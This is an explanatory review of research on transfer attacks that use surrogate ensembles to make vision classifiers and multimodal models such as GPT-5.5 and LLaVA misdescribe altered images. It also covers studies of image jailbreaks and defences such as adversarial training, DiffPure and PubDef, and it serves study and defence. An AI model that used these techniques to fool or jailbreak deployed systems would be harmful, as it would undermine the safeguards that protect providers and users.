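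Such figures also vary between research teams, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. At the same budget and threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 27.9% of images against Gemini 3.1 in tests by Wang and colleagues and on 38.2% in tests by Nie and colleagues.

Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models in any of these experiments. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images against GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning. Both models now have successors, so these results may not apply to the models now in use.

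### More surrogates or better algorithms?

Chuan Liu and colleagues advise researchers to focus on large-scale experiments rather than on intricate algorithms for a few surrogates. O-Attack tests that advice because it uses the same three encoders as M-Attack but a different algorithm. On the same ten models, the average success rate was 36.2% for M-Attack and 77.1% for O-Attack, so changing the algorithm more than doubled the success rate without adding surrogates.

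Extra computation does not explain the gain. FOA-Attack, an earlier method with the same three encoders, took about 284 seconds per image on one graphics card and averaged 46.2% over six models. O-Attack took about 245 seconds and averaged 81.4%.

O-Attack still benefits from more surrogates. Its average over the six models rose from 60.0% with one encoder to 81.4% with three. The fourth encoder, which added so little, was a version of one already in the ensemble, trained on different data. A less similar encoder might have added more.

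Wang and colleagues varied both the surrogates and the algorithm, though they tested the attacks only on six open models. Giving M-Attack the two extra surrogates raised its average success rate from 56.3% to 68.1%. PRAF-Attack, with the same five surrogates, reached 87.7%. The better algorithm added about 20 points, compared with about 12 for the extra surrogates.

The extra surrogates raised success against InternVL3-78B by 23 points and against the other five models by 7.5 to 11.4 points. One of those surrogates came from a much smaller InternVL3 model. But the shared family doesn't fully explain the larger gain, because the smallest gain was against InternVL3.5, a newer member of that family.

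Li and colleagues ran SSA-CWA, the algorithm in the scaling experiments, with its original ensemble and fooled GPT-4o on only 9% of images. Chuan Liu and colleagues averaged 86% with 12 encoders at the same budget. The difference can't be attributed to the number of encoders alone, because the two studies defined success differently. Li and colleagues required a description similar to that of a whole reference scene, while Chuan Liu and colleagues required only a mention of a cat, car, ship, deer or bird.

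Scale and algorithm are also harder to separate than the advice implies. O-Attack randomly switches off parts of each encoder during optimisation, so every step uses slightly different surrogates. Without this variation, its average fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. Like spectrum simulation, this technique gives some of the benefit of a larger ensemble with a few sets of weights.

These results are evidence against prioritizing scale over algorithms when ensembles are small. They don't show how much O-Attack would gain from 12 or 64 varied encoders. The gains from a better algorithm and from more surrogates might add up, or additional surrogates might help less once the algorithm is better.

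### Changing what a model sees and how it behaves

All these attacks make a model misdescribe an image. A jailbreak aims instead to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images optimised as jailbreaks transfer. Using more than 40 open multimodal models, they optimised each image to make harmful answers more likely across many different requests. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and useful the answers were.

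The images always worked on the models used to make them, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on others. The researchers then optimised one image on each of three ensembles of eight models. Every image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, so difficulty in attacking the whole ensemble does not explain why the images failed to transfer.

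Transfer failed even between models that shared a vision encoder or a language model. It occurred only between near-copies, which started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image made to attack one of these models raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model itself.

Transfer among these near-copies did improve as the ensemble grew from one model to two and then eight, and with eight it came close to the highest possible score. The exception was a model trained in two stages, the first of which adjusted only the connector, the component that passes the vision encoder's output to the language model. An attacker could not easily assemble such an ensemble for a closed commercial model, because it would require several near-copies of that model.

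Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connector is important to their result, which could explain the contrast with the other attacks. If an image resembles a cat to the vision encoder, the rest of the system only has to describe a cat, as it normally would. A jailbreak image has to produce an unusual response in the language model, and the signal that does this may depend on how a particular connector and language model work together. If so, attacks that change what a model sees should transfer more easily than attacks that change its behavior.

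The experiments don't isolate that difference, though. The jailbreak images had to work for many requests, and the researchers optimised them through entire multimodal models rather than vision encoders alone. They also lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say that transferable jailbreaks may exist. A fair comparison would pursue both aims with the same surrogates and a similar optimiser.

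The question was still open in 2026. Nie and colleagues cite the negative result as evidence that attacks often weaken on unseen models, but they also cite a newer paper by Lin and colleagues that proposes a way to make image jailbreaks transfer. The evidence so far suggests that closed weights protect more against image jailbreaks than against misdescription, since the jailbreaks worked reliably only on models whose weights the attacker had.

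Misdescribing an image can still affect what a model does with it. Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about photographs, some altered with O-Attack. Average accuracy was 60.7% on the originals and 16.1% on the altered versions.

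## Which defences hold as ensembles grow?

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop transfer attacks, so a developer has to train the model to resist altered images, clean each image before the model processes it, or monitor the service for signs of an attack. Chuan Liu and colleagues tested two adversarially trained classifiers and four cleaning methods, using the same 64 surrogates, optimiser and 8/255 budget as in their experiments on undefended classifiers.

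### How the six defences work

In adversarial training, the developer looks for the worst alteration δ of each training image and adjusts the model's weights θ so that it still gives the true label y:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so developers approximate it. The 2016 model approximates it with a single gradient step during training. This takes little compute, but a model can learn to make that step uninformative while staying weak to attacks that take several. The 2017 model was designed with transfer attacks in mind and trained on adversarial examples made on separate, fixed models. Its weights don't affect those examples, so it can't learn to weaken them.

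Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. With 8 levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 36 apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 8. But in about 22% of cases, the change moves the value across a rounding boundary and grows from 8 to about 36. Rounding therefore doesn't reduce the average change.

JPEG compression represents small blocks of the image as wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. This removes alterations that consist of fine noise. The spectrum simulation attack varies the strengths of similar wave patterns while it optimises the image, so its alterations probably survive compression better than most.

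HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, is a neural network that subtracts the suspected alteration from an image. Even a small alteration left in the pixels can grow as it passes through a classifier's layers, so HGD was trained to make a late layer of the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it does to the original, unaltered image. It won the defence track of the 2017 contest.

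DiffPure (2022) first adds random noise z to the image:

$$x'=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,z .$$

A diffusion model trained to turn noisy pictures into natural ones then removes the noise. The setting a, between 0 and 1, must be low enough for the noise to mask the alteration and high enough to keep the picture recognisable.

### Did larger ensembles break them?

The attack success rate against the defended models rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, as it did without defences. Larger ensembles raised the rate by more than 20 points against the adversarially trained models, more than 30 against DiffPure and more than 70 against HGD. The paper's introduction gives the increase only as "over 10%", perhaps as a minimum for all six.

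A gain of 70 points against HGD means that at least 70% of attacks succeeded with the largest ensembles. HGD is therefore a broken defence, especially as these attacks were targeted. The 20-point gain against the adversarially trained model shows only that at least 20% succeeded. If success rose from 5% to 25%, for example, that model would still stop three-quarters of the attacks.

Chuan Liu and colleagues conclude that adding surrogates can break "state-of-the-art defenses" such as DiffPure and adversarial training. DiffPure was two years old when they first posted the paper, and the other defences were older. Their result for HGD is convincing. For adversarial training, they cite the multi-step method that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, but neither of the two adversarially trained models they tested uses it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the standard form of adversarial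 training resists attacks that use 64 surrogates.

DiffPure may be weak because the alterations made with a large ensemble start to resemble fur or antlers, and a diffusion model that restores natural pictures might restore those too. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

The test was also easier for the defences because the attack was not adapted to them. It optimised images on surrogates that had ordinary training and no defences.

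### Surrogates trained like the target model

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a theoretical reason why that choice could matter. They treat the target models and the surrogates as draws from two different populations. The attacker's average loss on the target models is then the average loss on the surrogate population plus the gap between the two. In its simplest version, their bound is

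$$R_{\text{target}}(x)\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{sur}}(x)+\text{sharpness}+D+e_T .$$

The first term is the average loss on the attacker's T surrogates. Sharpness is the most this loss can rise within a small distance of x. D is the largest difference between the two populations' average losses on any image that fools the surrogates well. The last term, e_T, accounts for the limited number of surrogates.

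Adding surrogates from the same population shrinks e_T but does not change D. If the target model was adversarially trained and the surrogates were not, D could stay large no matter how many surrogates the attacker adds.

The bound doesn't help predict success rates, because the loss in the theorem can't exceed 1, while e_T alone is about 20 with 64 surrogates and 150,528 pixel values if the "small distance" equals the perturbation budget. The bound is useful for showing which quantities an attacker can influence.

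To reduce D, Zheng and colleagues combine convolutional and transformer-like surrogates, training some of each normally and others adversarially. They also save several versions of each network during training to get some variety within each of these four kinds. Like CWA, their attack searches for flat regions of the loss, but it does so separately for each surrogate. They report higher success than 23 earlier attacks in tests that included adversarially trained target models.

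If their reasoning is right, adversarially trained surrogates should help most against adversarially trained target models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) directly compares versions of LLaVA built around four vision encoders. One was an ordinary CLIP encoder, and another was FARE, a CLIP encoder with some adversarial training added afterwards. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were adversarially trained on a very large collection of captioned images and then on ImageNet.

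They made untargeted adversarial examples on each version at a budget of 8/255 and showed them to all four. The scores below measure how closely the models' captions match captions written by people, so a lower score means a more successful attack:

| Images made on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
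| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Images made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on the three robust versions. Images made on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by 15 points and FARE's by 21. AdvXL-H is closely related to AdvXL-G, which could explain the first drop but not the second, because FARE descends from CLIP and was still more vulnerable to images made on AdvXL-H than to those made on CLIP.

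These attacks used one surrogate at a time, so they don't show what a mixed ensemble of 64 would achieve. They do show that a model can look nearly immune when tested only with ordinary surrogates, even though it isn't. The gains that Chuan Liu and colleagues measured against adversarially trained classifiers may therefore be smaller than an attacker could achieve with the same number of better-chosen surrogates.

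### Training against the public models

The attacker's surrogates are mostly public, so the defender can download them too. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, used this to build a defence. They assume that the attacker uses public models, can't train new ones and can't query the target model many times. The attacker must then choose from a finite list of pairs, each made up of a public model and a known attack algorithm.

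One paper models the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is accuracy on the altered images. A small version of the game has four public models and one attack algorithm. The defender trains four classifiers, each against images generated from a different public model, and picks among them at random. When both sides play optimally, accuracy averages 73.0%.

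The defender does better with a single classifier trained against all the options at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\Big].$$

Here xᵢ is the image altered by the i-th option, and πᵢ is the weight the defender gives to that option. With equal weights, accuracy was between 90.4% and 96.3% against each of the four attacks. The defender can prepare all the altered images in advance because, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, they don't depend on the classifier's changing weights. The researchers estimate that this roughly halves training time.

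Sitawarin and colleagues found that a defender can train against four public models instead of all of them, which would take much more computation. How a public model had been trained mattered more than its architecture. They sorted the models into four groups and used one from each: ordinary training, two kinds of adversarial training, and training to withstand corruptions such as blur. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using up to 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about a point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about a point. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points.

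For ImageNet, where they used three groups, they tested the defence against 264 attacks (24 public models times 11 algorithms) and recorded accuracy under the most damaging one:

| ImageNet classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 62% for the last figure. Part of PubDef's lead comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered photographs. Under attack, it kept about 80% of that accuracy, while the adversarially trained model kept about 57% of its own. The worst attack lowered PubDef's accuracy by 7.6 points more than the attacks it had trained against did, so the protection carried over fairly well to unfamiliar models and algorithms.

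There is much less evidence on ensembles. Sitawarin and colleagues made three ensembles of four public models each and ran all 11 algorithms on them. The best of these 33 attacks left the CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the best attack from a single public model. This doesn't show that ensembles are weaker, because the single-model figure is the lowest accuracy from 264 attacks and the ensemble figure is the lowest from only 33. Sitawarin and colleagues left more advanced ensemble attacks, including the Common Weakness Attack, to future work.

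PubDef could fail against 64 surrogates if such a large ensemble produces alterations unlike those used to train PubDef. It could also hold, since the ensemble would consist of the same kinds of public model that PubDef is trained to resist. Repeating the experiment by Chuan Liu and colleagues on a PubDef classifier would be a good test. An attacker might also get around PubDef by training a private surrogate, as Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge.

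### Robust vision encoders

PubDef protects classifiers that have a fixed list of labels. For multimodal models, the natural place for a defence is the vision encoder, since most successful attacks work by changing its output. Earlier defences such as FARE adjust an existing CLIP encoder but keep its output close to the original, so that it still works with the attached language model. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead took encoders that had been adversarially trained from the start on large collections of captioned images, and trained LLaVA to use them.

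The following results are for white-box attacks at 8/255, the hardest case for a defence. The caption scores average two collections and the answer accuracies four:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Answers, no attack | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
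| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The AdvXLCLIP-L encoder is the same size as the CLIP one. When there is no attack, it lowers caption scores by about 4 points and answer scores by about 3, much less than FARE does. But under attack, the model answers only about half as many questions correctly as it does normally.

The order of training matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it gained no resistance to the strong attack. Pairing a robust encoder with an ordinary one also failed, because the attacker needs to fool only the weaker encoder. On one caption collection, AdvXL-G alone scored 75.6 under a white-box attack, but 10.9 when the model also used CLIP.

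Another test used a transfer attack, SSA-CWA, with five surrogates and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack altered 100 photographs from the 2017 contest to stop models recognising the main object, and GPT-4 judged the models' descriptions. Models with the AdvXLCLIP encoders identified the object 10% to 12% more often than those with the closest robust alternatives.

This comes closest to testing modern encoders against the attack used in the scaling experiments, but it covers only one ensemble size, so it can't show whether the advantage shrinks as surrogates are added. The surrogates were also standard ViT, ConvNeXt and SigLIP encoders, and the transfer results above suggest that attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates would have been harder to resist.

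Robustness to one kind of perturbation doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Huang and colleagues, who tested the logarithmic law with a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, found that adversarially tuned CLIP encoders remained vulnerable to kinds of perturbation they weren't trained on. Limiting how much each pixel value can change is convenient for research, but a real attacker need not respect that limit.

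More computing power may not make adversarially trained classifiers fully robust. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training improves with larger models and more data. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier was 74% accurate under white-box attack, and their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that people would also reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some alterations make such small images ambiguous.

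That ceiling applies to small images and white-box attacks. PubDef's 88.6% on the same dataset is close to it, but only because its attacker has to rely on transfer. Chuan Liu and colleagues doubt that such laws apply to multimodal models, since the smallest of the three they first tested was the hardest to fool. This is weak evidence because those models differed in much more than size.

### Adding noise or reasoning at the time of use

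Some defences do not change the model's weights. Malik and colleagues added random noise to each image before an ordinary LLaVA processed it. Under white-box attack, this raised performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on unaltered images. It still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and optimised the image over many noisy copies, but the researchers caution that it does not hold against an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence.

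The noise works because these adversarial examples are fragile. A little noise barely changes the encoder's output for a normal photograph, but it raises the cosine similarity between the outputs for an altered photograph and its original from 0.53 to 0.71. Images from large ensembles may be less fragile, because CWA favours flat regions of the loss and spectrum simulation already optimises over noisy copies. The noise defence therefore needs testing against those methods before anyone relies on it to stop transfer attacks.

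Changing the text prompt, for example to warn the model that the image may have been altered, helped the ordinary LLaVA only marginally. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reliably defend against O-Attack either. If the encoder has encoded a boat as something like a sheep, the reasoning starts from the wrong evidence, although it might still reveal that a sheep makes no sense in the scene.

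### Watching for suspicious queries

An attacker who builds an image by querying the target model often sends it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A provider can look for these near-copies, limit the number of requests or make its feedback less precise. Sitawarin and colleagues tested one defence of this type, which adds random noise to the input, against an attack with 1,000 queries. PubDef alone kept 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding the noise raised this to as much as 79.8%.

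A transfer attack leaves no trail of queries, because the attacker does all the optimisation on their own computers. The provider may receive only the one image used in the attack. Adding surrogates increases the attacker's computation but doesn't make the attack more visible to the provider. Even hybrid attacks can be hard to spot, since Cai and colleagues' method needed only about three queries per image.

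Monitoring still limits what an attacker can do after a failure. An attacker whose images work 30% of the time can try several, unless the first failure has consequences. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore consider their assumptions most realistic for tasks such as authentication, where a failed attempt exposes the attacker at once. Attacks on a general-purpose chatbot are harder for the provider to detect, because a wrong description of an uploaded photograph looks much like an ordinary mistake.
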